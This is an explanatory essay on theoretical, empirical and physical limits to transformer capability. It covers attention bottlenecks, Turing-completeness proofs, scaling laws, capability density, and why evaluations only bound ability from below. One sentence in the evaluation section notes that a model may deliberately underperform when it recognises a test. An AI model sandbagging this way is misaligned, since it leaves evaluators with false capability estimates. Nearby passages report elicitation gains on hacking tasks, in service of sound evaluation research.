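The proof involves three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier, who must name the profession of John's mother, knows only that the question is about John. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so she has to send her whole list of professions. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and distinguishing them takes n log n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and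 Xavier will get some question wrong.

A transformer layer is limited in the same way as Xavier. Each head gives the token for "John" a weighted average, and the tokens of the profession list contribute d numbers to its numerator and one to its denominator. With p bits per number, H heads therefore carry only H(d + 1)p bits from that list.

For example, a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The theorem applies once the lists have more than about 14,400 entries. Peng and colleagues also proved a minimum error rate, which is about 18% for lists of 30,000 entries, averaged over all possible lists and questions. Doubling the number of heads doubles the number of bits the layer can carry. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound that depends on size and takes effect at realistic list lengths.

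However, large language models have dozens of layers, and a second layer can use what the first one found. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the table needed last comes first. In a decoder, the tokens of that table can't see anything that comes after them, so they can't prepare the relevant entry in advance. A later token has to find the result of one lookup before it can ask for the next. Chen and colleagues showed that a decoder with L layers fails if

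Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do the task even if it is very narrow, and so can a one-layer decoder that writes down each intermediate result in a chain of thought.

The exponent is so small that this bound doesn't apply to any prompt a user could type. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so for a network with the same heads as in the example, the theorem applies only to prompts of more than about 10^1,355 tokens. Each further layer multiplies the number of digits in that minimum length by 16. The proof does show that depth matters and that a chain of thought can replace it.

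An earlier theorem had a similar weakness. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that transformers can't determine whether a sentence has an even or odd number of negations if the sentence can be any length. Peng and colleagues point out that this limit seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have since built transformers that solve the problem reliably for all practical purposes.

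### One small network that can run any program

Once a network can write and reread its own text, most of these limits disappear. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a single transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can compute every computable function. The prompt must contain the right program, and the context window (the recent text the network can see) must be long enough for the task. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on networks whose parameters or precision grew with the length of the input.

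Li and Wang's network simulates a Post machine, which works like a Turing machine but keeps its data in a queue instead of on a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and follows its rules to add a symbol at the back. A full context window also acts as a queue, since each new token pushes out the oldest one. Every token in the network records a symbol and the machine's current state. The attention head retrieves the symbol from the oldest token in the window, and the newest token supplies the state. The rest of the layer then looks up the rule for that combination and outputs the next token.

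Suppose the queue holds 0110 and the program needs to change the third symbol to 0. The network has to rewrite all four symbols to make this change. It copies the first 0 and the first 1 to the back, writes a 0 in place of the third symbol, and copies the last 0. The window then holds 0100.

The network has one layer and one attention head, and for a machine with 64 states it needs a vocabulary of only 192 tokens and 14 numbers per token. Some universal machines have fewer than 64 states. A larger task requires a longer window and an adjustment to the formula that marks the oldest token, but no new parameters. The network's small size doesn't conflict with Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex, because a program in the prompt counts as part of the predictor.

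Li and Wang add that the prompt doesn't need to contain a program for the task, because the network could run Levin's universal search. This procedure tries all possible programs and solves any search problem as fast as the best program for it, up to a constant factor. That factor can be astronomically large, so the network would be slow, like Legg's small predictor.

Li and Wang's main theorem also includes an upper bound. With a window of length s, networks of fixed bit-size can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. A Turing machine can solve more problems with more memory, so these networks can solve more with a longer window. A particular network with a limited window must eventually repeat itself if it always continues the same window in the same way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are 10^5,000,000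 possible windows, so the repetition must start after at most that many tokens. This limit comes from the memory available while the network runs, not from the number of parameters, and files or other tools outside the window can raise it.

### How long the chain of thought has to be

Copying the whole queue to change one symbol is slow. To simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of memory, Li and Wang's first network writes up to about t × s tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a million cells and ten million steps come to 10^13 tokens, which would take more than 3,000 years at 100 tokens per second.

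*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) later reduced the number of tokens per step from s to about s^c by using many queues of increasing length. The shortest queues hold the symbols needed soonest, and the network rarely has to move data in or out of the long ones. The exponent c gets smaller as the number of heads times the number of layers grows. For a machine with two tapes, six layers of six heads are enough for c = 1/3, and the same task then takes about a billion tokens, or roughly four months. By the paper's formula, a network with 6,000 heads in total, which is realistic for a large language model, would need only about two tokens per step. In these constructions, a larger network can solve the same problems with far less text.

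Zhou and Lu reduced the number of tokens further in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (October 2026). Their network runs the same block of layers L times before it writes each token, so one token covers L steps of the imitation. This shortens both the text and the window by a factor of L. With L = 100, the billion tokens become ten million, and the window shrinks from about a million tokens to about 10,000.

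With looping, the network still runs its block about a billion times, and its cache, the store of intermediate results from earlier tokens, still has to hold the machine's entire memory. Zhou and Lu assume the cache already contains the input in the right arrangement and don't count the work of putting it there. Their result still shows that the length of a visible chain of thought can be a poor measure of how much reasoning a network has done.

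### What weights can express and what training finds

All these proofs use weights chosen by hand. They show that some setting of the weights runs any program, but not that training on text or rewards would find it. Zhou and Lu suspect that their looped networks would be hard to train, because the text contains only every Lth step and ordinary training gives no feedback on the steps in between.

The constructions also simplify the network. Li and Wang use "hardmax" attention, in which a head gives weight only to the highest-scoring tokens, whereas real transformers use "softmax" attention, which gives every token some weight. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, studied more realistic networks, with softmax attention and rounded numbers. They found that 16-bit precision is enough for their constructions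 with windows of up to around 10^38 tokens.

Their networks must grow with the task, but slowly. To run a program for up to t steps, a network needs a number of parameters proportional to (log t)³, so squaring the number of steps requires about eight times as many parameters. If the network can periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary alone, its size depends on the memory the program needs rather than the number of steps.

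Brösamle and Eckstein then trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by depth-first search, a method that fills in a digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction, and goes back to try another digit. Models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, but models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed once their text exceeded a certain length. Larger models could handle longer text, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic made almost no difference.

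Size therefore affected how much of its theoretical power a trained model could use. The experiment covered only one task and small models, and a failure after one training run doesn't prove that no setting of the weights would succeed. Suitable weights can also exist but be hard to find by training. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that some setting of a transformer's weights can follow the state of a simple machine with a fixed number of states, but they note that transformers are hard to train to do this.

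### Does the cost of a forward pass set a ceiling?

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka and Varin Sikka argue that a language model, or an agent built on one, must give wrong answers to tasks that take n³ steps or more on an input of size n. They reason that a transformer compares every pair of tokens in its prompt, so a forward pass over N tokens takes about N²d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. Some problems are known to need more steps than that.

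The argument is sound in principle for a single pass, because a network can't solve a problem that needs more operations than the pass performs. But this limit is less restrictive than it looks. One of the argument's own examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the textbook method. With n = 100, that is a million multiplications. The two matrices have 20,000 entries, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and a single pass already compares hundreds of millions of pairs of tokens. If a network gets the answer wrong, as it may well do, the reason isn't a lack of operations.

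The argument fails when the network writes a chain of thought, because each token adds another pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof that if the chain can grow as a fixed power of the input length, suitable transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including every problem that can be solved in n³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models still perform the same limited operation for each token and that their token budgets are too small for many tasks. The budgets are too small for some tasks, but a developer can raise them without changing the network. Another of their examples is listing every string of a given length. As the length grows, this soon becomes impossible for any computer or person, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to language models. An agent can also multiply matrices by writing a short program and running it on an ordinary computer.

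### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program with human-like intelligence may exist but argue that machine learning can't find it in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer with an ideal learning method and as many examples of human behaviour as she can use. Her task is to produce a program that behaves as a human might, even if only slightly more often than chance.

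Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this learning problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows too fast for any realistic computer as the situations become more complex. They show that a fast method for it would also solve another problem that theorists believe is intractable. The proof assumes a standard but unproved version of P ≠ NP for algorithms that can use random numbers.

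In a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects to an assumption about the data. The proof turns a learning method into a solver for the hard problem by giving it examples constructed from that problem. A method that learns human behaviour needn't work on those examples, because they may look nothing like human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every describable pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a fast method that learns the particular patterns humans produce.

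Guerzhoy identifies two barriers. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is itself hard to learn. The second is accounting for the built-in preferences of a particular learning system, which make some patterns much easier for it to learn than others. Without such a definition, the same reasoning would apply to any task people use machine learning for, including tasks that networks learn easily, such as distinguishing photographs of cats and dogs.

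### A conjecture that turned out to be false

Many limits on what networks can compute depend on conjectures. For example, Peng and colleagues argue that transformers with any number of layers can't do several elementary computations needed for logic puzzles and long multiplication if the inputs are large enough. Their argument assumes a conjecture about computer memory that resembles P ≠ NP.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis, one of the most widely used conjectures of this kind, is false. Anthropic then released its own proof. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of "true" and "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". According to the hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version says that for conditions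 with more variables, no method can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

The theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a less important factor, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute both versions of the hypothesis. The gain is tiny at ordinary sizes. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is still about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

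The refutation matters more for theorems that assumed the hypothesis. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents. They also proved, assuming the stronger hypothesis, that no model can do this if its running time grows more slowly than the square of the input length n, for example as n^1.9. This would rule out many faster replacements for attention.

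Their argument relies on the "orthogonal vectors" problem, which asks whether a collection of n lists of 0s and 1s contains two lists that never have a 1 in the same place. The stronger hypothesis implied that no method is much faster than comparing all the pairs, but it has been refuted and can no longer support that claim. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, and the new algorithm doesn't give a faster way to compare the lists. But Alman and Yu's limit now depends on assuming directly that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard.

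People believe such conjectures largely because attempts to disprove them have failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a two-year-old note by Gasarch on why he believed P ≠ NP. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast method for SAT and failed to find one, which he considered worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He was more persuaded by the fact that a fast method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

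P ≠ NP is the claim that some of these problems, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, have no fast method of solution. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. Fortnow explains that to prove P ≠ NP, someone would have to show that no set of neural network weights, and no other efficient algorithm, can solve a problem like this. He adds that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

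Theorists came closer in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square grid of numbers. But Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. The result doesn't separate P from NP, and he sees no technique in it that would.

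Theorists' confidence in P ≠ NP has shifted only slightly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could come soon, while Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not set a ceiling for a network of a given size, because P ≠ NP is a claim about how fast the work grows as problems get larger. It would also limit human mathematicians and every other kind of computer as much as neural networks. Fortnow notes that it could be true while neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

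## What do measurements say about the best a given size can do?

Measurements suggest a limit on how well a network of a given size can predict text, but that limit applies only to networks built and trained in one particular way. Developers keep finding better ways to build and train networks. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of parameters an open model needed to reach a given test score halved about every three and a half months, and nobody has measured where this progress stops.

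### A formula for prediction loss

Developers judge a language model's predictions by its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, while one that always gives it 1/6 has a loss of 1.79.

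Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, most with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence like "My favourite colour is" will end. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. With α at about 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^α by about a fifth.

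The formula was meant to help developers divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase both in roughly equal proportion, and that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text used to train them. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

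### The limit for 70 billion parameters

With unlimited training text, the last term of the formula disappears and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. With the constants from 2022, a model with 70 billion parameters approaches

1.6934 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.3392 ≈ 1.693 + 0.085 ≈ 1.78

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph by reading off the position and colour of each dot, and the formula fitted them poorly. The original team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The old constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, and they give a limit of

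1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 ≈ 1.90

A loss of 1.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the right token, compared with 16% for a network of unlimited size.

This kind of limit can show that a model is too small to match another, however much text it is trained on. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97. With more training text, the loss of a model with 7 billion parameters would approach 2.00 but never fall below it, so the model could not match Chinchilla. The smallest model that could has about 11 billion parameters.

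But the limit is uncertain even for Chinchilla's own design. The two sets of constants describe largely the same experiments, yet their limits differ by 0.12, more than the whole size term. The limit also assumes unlimited text, which is far beyond anything the researchers tested. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in computation grows between the models it was fitted to and those it is applied to. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one full set of results, its errors were about a third as large for larger models, but only slightly smaller for the most distant predictions.

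### A limit for one training recipe

The constants also depend on the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data and training method. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues switched to a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which lowered the loss without adding parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same type of formula to diffusion models, which fill in a passage gradually instead of writing it one token at a time. For a given amount of computation, these models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times the training data given by Chinchilla's rule, and correspondingly fewer parameters. A curve fitted to one recipe therefore doesn't set a limit on what a better recipe could achieve at the same size.

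Prediction loss is also a poor substitute for intelligence. Chinchilla predicted every part of a large, varied text collection better than Gopher, but scored worse on MMLU's questions about college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. The loss averages over all tokens equally, so it would hardly change if a model learned to get the decisive step of a proof right.

A model whose loss reached E would perfectly imitate the people who wrote the text, including their mistakes. Given the first half of a flawed argument, it would predict the flawed conclusion. A system could therefore become much more capable than those writers without its loss falling any further. The formula also describes models trained only to predict text. It doesn't account for two methods developers now use, which are further training with rewards for correct answers and letting models write a chain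 of thought.

### Smaller models with the same scores

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured progress by test scores instead of loss. They define a model's capability density as

parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. To find the size of the matching reference model, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted two curves. The first predicts a reference model's loss on the correct answers to test questions from its size and training data. The second converts that loss into a score, and is S-shaped because scores level off at chance for weak models and at full marks for strong ones. Working backwards from a model's score through both curves gives the size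 that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match it.

Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The team's November 2025 version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls to about a tenth in a year. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, released in February 2024, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from September 2023. Developers can't get this improvement just by compressing existing models, which Xiao and colleagues found usually lowers their density.

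The densing law describes a rate of progress and gives no ceiling. It can't hold for long, because if the number of parameters a task needs kept halving every 3.5 months, a task that takes 70 billion parameters today would take one parameter in ten and a half years. The measure is also undefined for a model that scores higher than the reference recipe could with a trillion tokens and any number of parameters, because there is no reference size to compare it with. Xiao and colleagues add that the rate depends on which tests and reference models they use.

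Newer models have continued the trend. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares open models on one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests:

| Model | Year of release | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 117 billion | 33 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2026 | 27 billion | 46 |
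| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 47 |

Qwen3.6 27B far outscores Llama 3 70B with well under half as many parameters. It also nearly matches a model released the same week with ten times as many parameters, although the larger model uses only 13 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the AI company's 276-billion-parameter model, released in July 2026, performs about as well as its 975-billion-parameter model.

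Scores can also rise quickly when the size stays the same. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026, four months after Qwen3.6 27B. The new model scored 61.7 on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.5, and 33.4 on JobBench, a test of professional tasks, up from 21.8, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026). The April model therefore hadn't reached the best scores possible with 27 billion parameters.

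Some of the gain comes from using more computation per answer, so the newer model, though smaller, doesn't always take less computation to run. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On its default setting, it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and then 3,223 tokens for the drawing, which took 21 minutes in total. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about three times the computation a 70-billion-parameter model would need to write a drawing of the same length without reasoning first.

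### Seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model goes much further in replacing size with computation, solving about 45% of the first set of ARC puzzles with 7 million parameters. As Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) describes in *Less is More*, the network has only two layers and keeps its current answer and a set of working notes in memory. Each cycle runs the network six times to revise the notes and once to revise the answer, and three cycles make one round of improvement. With up to 16 rounds, a puzzle can take 336 passes through the same two layers, equivalent in depth to a 672-layer network.

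A similar network with 5 million parameters solved 87% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 examples. Trained on as few examples, a four-layer version with twice as many parameters, run fewer times per cycle, solved 79.5%.

When the model came out, it scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vastly larger general-purpose model. But each of Jolicoeur-Martineau's networks solves only the type of puzzle it was built for, so the scores don't show how many tasks a network that small could handle at once.

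### Do small models owe their scores to the tests?

A common objection is that small models do well because their developers train them on problems that resemble the tests, or because they give up breadth. The evidence for lost breadth is strong for factual knowledge. If the densing law applied to the obscure facts in Li's test, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, the increase was about 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A small modern model may therefore match an old large one at mathematics while knowing far fewer facts.

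The evidence on tuning to the tests is less clear. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index so that 60% comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. The gap between the best open model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12. We would expect this if developers of open models had been tuning them to public tests, but the new index also contains different and harder tasks, which could also explain the change. The gap also concerns the best open models of any size, so it doesn't show that small models in particular had inflated scores.

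Small models have kept improving on the revised index. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5, a new 15-billion-parameter model, a score of 11, compared with 6 for a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. Both are far behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 in October. MiniCPM5 also beats the larger Qwen3.8 27B on a test of factual knowledge, scoring −2 to Qwen's −6. This is weak evidence against Li's result, because the test penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so a model can score higher by declining to answer when it doesn't know.

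### How much room is left for better software?

Measurements haven't found a ceiling, so forecasters estimate how far away it might be. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) concludes that better software could make AI training about a trillion times more efficient.

The estimate starts from Forethought's assumption that the human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought projected that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 operations, assuming that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 is about as capable as a person for each operation it performs, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which accounts for the first five factors of ten in the estimate.

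Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 factors of ten, because the brain is probably not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they study could be better chosen. Evolution also found the brain's methods by blind search, within the limits of biology. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

The weakest part is the 4 to 10 factors of ten for improving on the brain. The range spans a factor of a million, and nobody has observed a learner that much more efficient than a human to check it against. The first five factors of ten depend on a projection and on treating a model and a person as equals, although a model may know far more facts than any person and still fail at tasks most people find easy. Despite the title, the software estimate uses no law of physics. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and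 says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 3 to 6 a year. At that pace, it would fall by 12 factors of ten in roughly 15 to 25 years, though AI systems that do AI research might make this happen much sooner. Even a precise figure would not give a ceiling for a network of a given size, because developers can use the computation they save to train a larger network.

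### How much computation is enough?

The research group Epoch AI uses scaling laws in its "Direct Approach" to estimate how much training computation would be enough for a model to do a human task. The idea is that if nobody can tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model can do whatever part of a scientist's work consists of writing them.

The scaling law gives the excess loss L − E, which is the average evidence per token that a person wrote a human text, as measured by a judge who knows exactly how people and the model write. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.157. Odds of 10 to 1 require evidence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so the judge needs about 2.3/0.157 ≈ 15 tokens. Real judges are less perceptive and need longer texts, which the method allows for. A larger model with more training has a smaller excess loss, so its imitation goes undetected for longer.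 To estimate the computation needed for a task, forecasters choose how long the imitation must go undetected and use the scaling law to find the combination of N and D that achieves this with the least computation.

The result is an upper bound on the computation needed for an ability, since a model might acquire the ability long before it can imitate people perfectly. It does not limit how capable a model of a given size can be. With unlimited training text, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's recipe would have an excess loss of 0.081, and the ideal judge would need about 28 tokens to tell its text from a person's. This limits how long the model can pass for a human writer, but not how well it can do other tasks, since a pocket calculator multiplies better than any human writer without being able to pass for one.

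### What physics limits

Physics sets firmer limits, but they apply to computers, not to what programs achieve. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this minimum, called Landauer's limit, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, so a joule could power at most 3 × 10^19 operations, compared with about 10^13 on the chips of early 2025. At 140 billion operations per token, a 70-billion-parameter network could produce about 70 tokens per joule on those chips and about 200 million at the limit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do even better.

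A theorem by the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin also limits speed. A system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h clearly distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. The limit for a kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, is about 5 × 10^50 states per second.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a finite space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, this comes to about 10^42 bits. A 140-gigabyte network has about 10^12 bits, so its file size limits the information it can hold far more tightly than the Bekenstein bound does.

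All these limits count operations or bits, but how much a program achieves with them depends on its method. For example, sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while repeatedly merging sorted lists into longer ones takes about 20 million. Switching to merging therefore speeds up the sort as much as a computer 25,000 times as fast would. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparisons can do much better than merging. Nobody has a similar proof for the tasks that make up general intelligence, so a limit on operations doesn't give a useful limit on intelligence.

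## Why do tests and benchmarks bound ability only from below?

Passing a test shows that a system can do the task, but failing shows only that it didn't do the task in one particular set-up. The same network might succeed with a clearer prompt, a better tool or more time. Tests can therefore show that a network's ability reaches at least a certain level, but can't by themselves show that it goes no higher. High scores can also mislead, for example if the questions leaked into the training data.

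### One success and many failures

A system's capability at a task is the best performance it can reach under some allowed way of using it. If S(m,w) is the score of model m when someone uses it in way w, and W is the set of allowed ways, then

C(m) = the highest S(m,w) for any w in W

Each test measures S for a single w, so its result is only a lower bound on the capability C(m). To prove an upper bound, evaluators would have to show that S stays within that bound for every w in W, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

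One success is convincing evidence of ability only if luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that guesses at a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, but it won't write a correct proof by guessing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability, which requires that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried". A single correct proof shows that the system can succeed, but evaluators need more attempts to find out how often it does.

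In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply this reasoning to dangerous abilities such as hacking. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have done enough elicitation, the work of getting a system's best performance out of it. In one set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

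Even a long run of failures supports only a narrow conclusion. If a model had a 1% success rate on a task, the probability that it would fail 300 independent tries in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Evaluators who see 300 failures can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for the prompt, tools and time limit they used. This bound also applies only to the success rate per try. A model with a 0.9% success rate, which is compatible with the 300 failures, would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

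A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, for example if it recognises that it is taking a test.

Published failures are often weaker evidence than they look. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested models well behind the best ones available at the time, although the gap was only about a third as large among papers that stated when they ran their tests. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21% reported whether the model's reasoning was switched on. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine features of a set-up each independently cut a model's performance by 10%, only 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests, so they can't say how many published failures a better model or set-up would reverse.

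### Better scores from the same weights

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to raise a score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. By this measure, putting a few solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training computation on one set of language tests. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many tests, though each answer then took about ten times as much computation. These estimates are rough because they rely on results from other papers, and the models are now old.

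The effect of tools varies more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, but not the same 46. With web search, it repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem that it solved without search. GLM 5.3, an open model, solved five fewer problems with web search (21 instead of 26), mostly because it made a sign error early in a series of linked problems. Each agent attempted the problems only once in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In any case, a worse result with a tool doesn't lower a model's capability, because capability depends on the best allowed way of using the model.

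What a model can carry over from one step to the next may matter even more. ARC Prize tested Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles at six reasoning settings, both with only the notes it chose to keep and with software that preserved its hidden reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
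| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, the score rises by smaller increments at the top settings, so an evaluator who saw only these scores might have concluded that the model was approaching its limit between 60% and 70%. But the same weights scored 96.7% with no reasoning at each step when the software preserved the model's state.

With a chain of thought of unlimited length, even a small network can in principle run any program, and measurements show that longer runs help in practice. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents increasing numbers of tokens per task. About 8% of one set of hacking tasks were solved only when the agents could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours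 until it had at least 30 million tokens.

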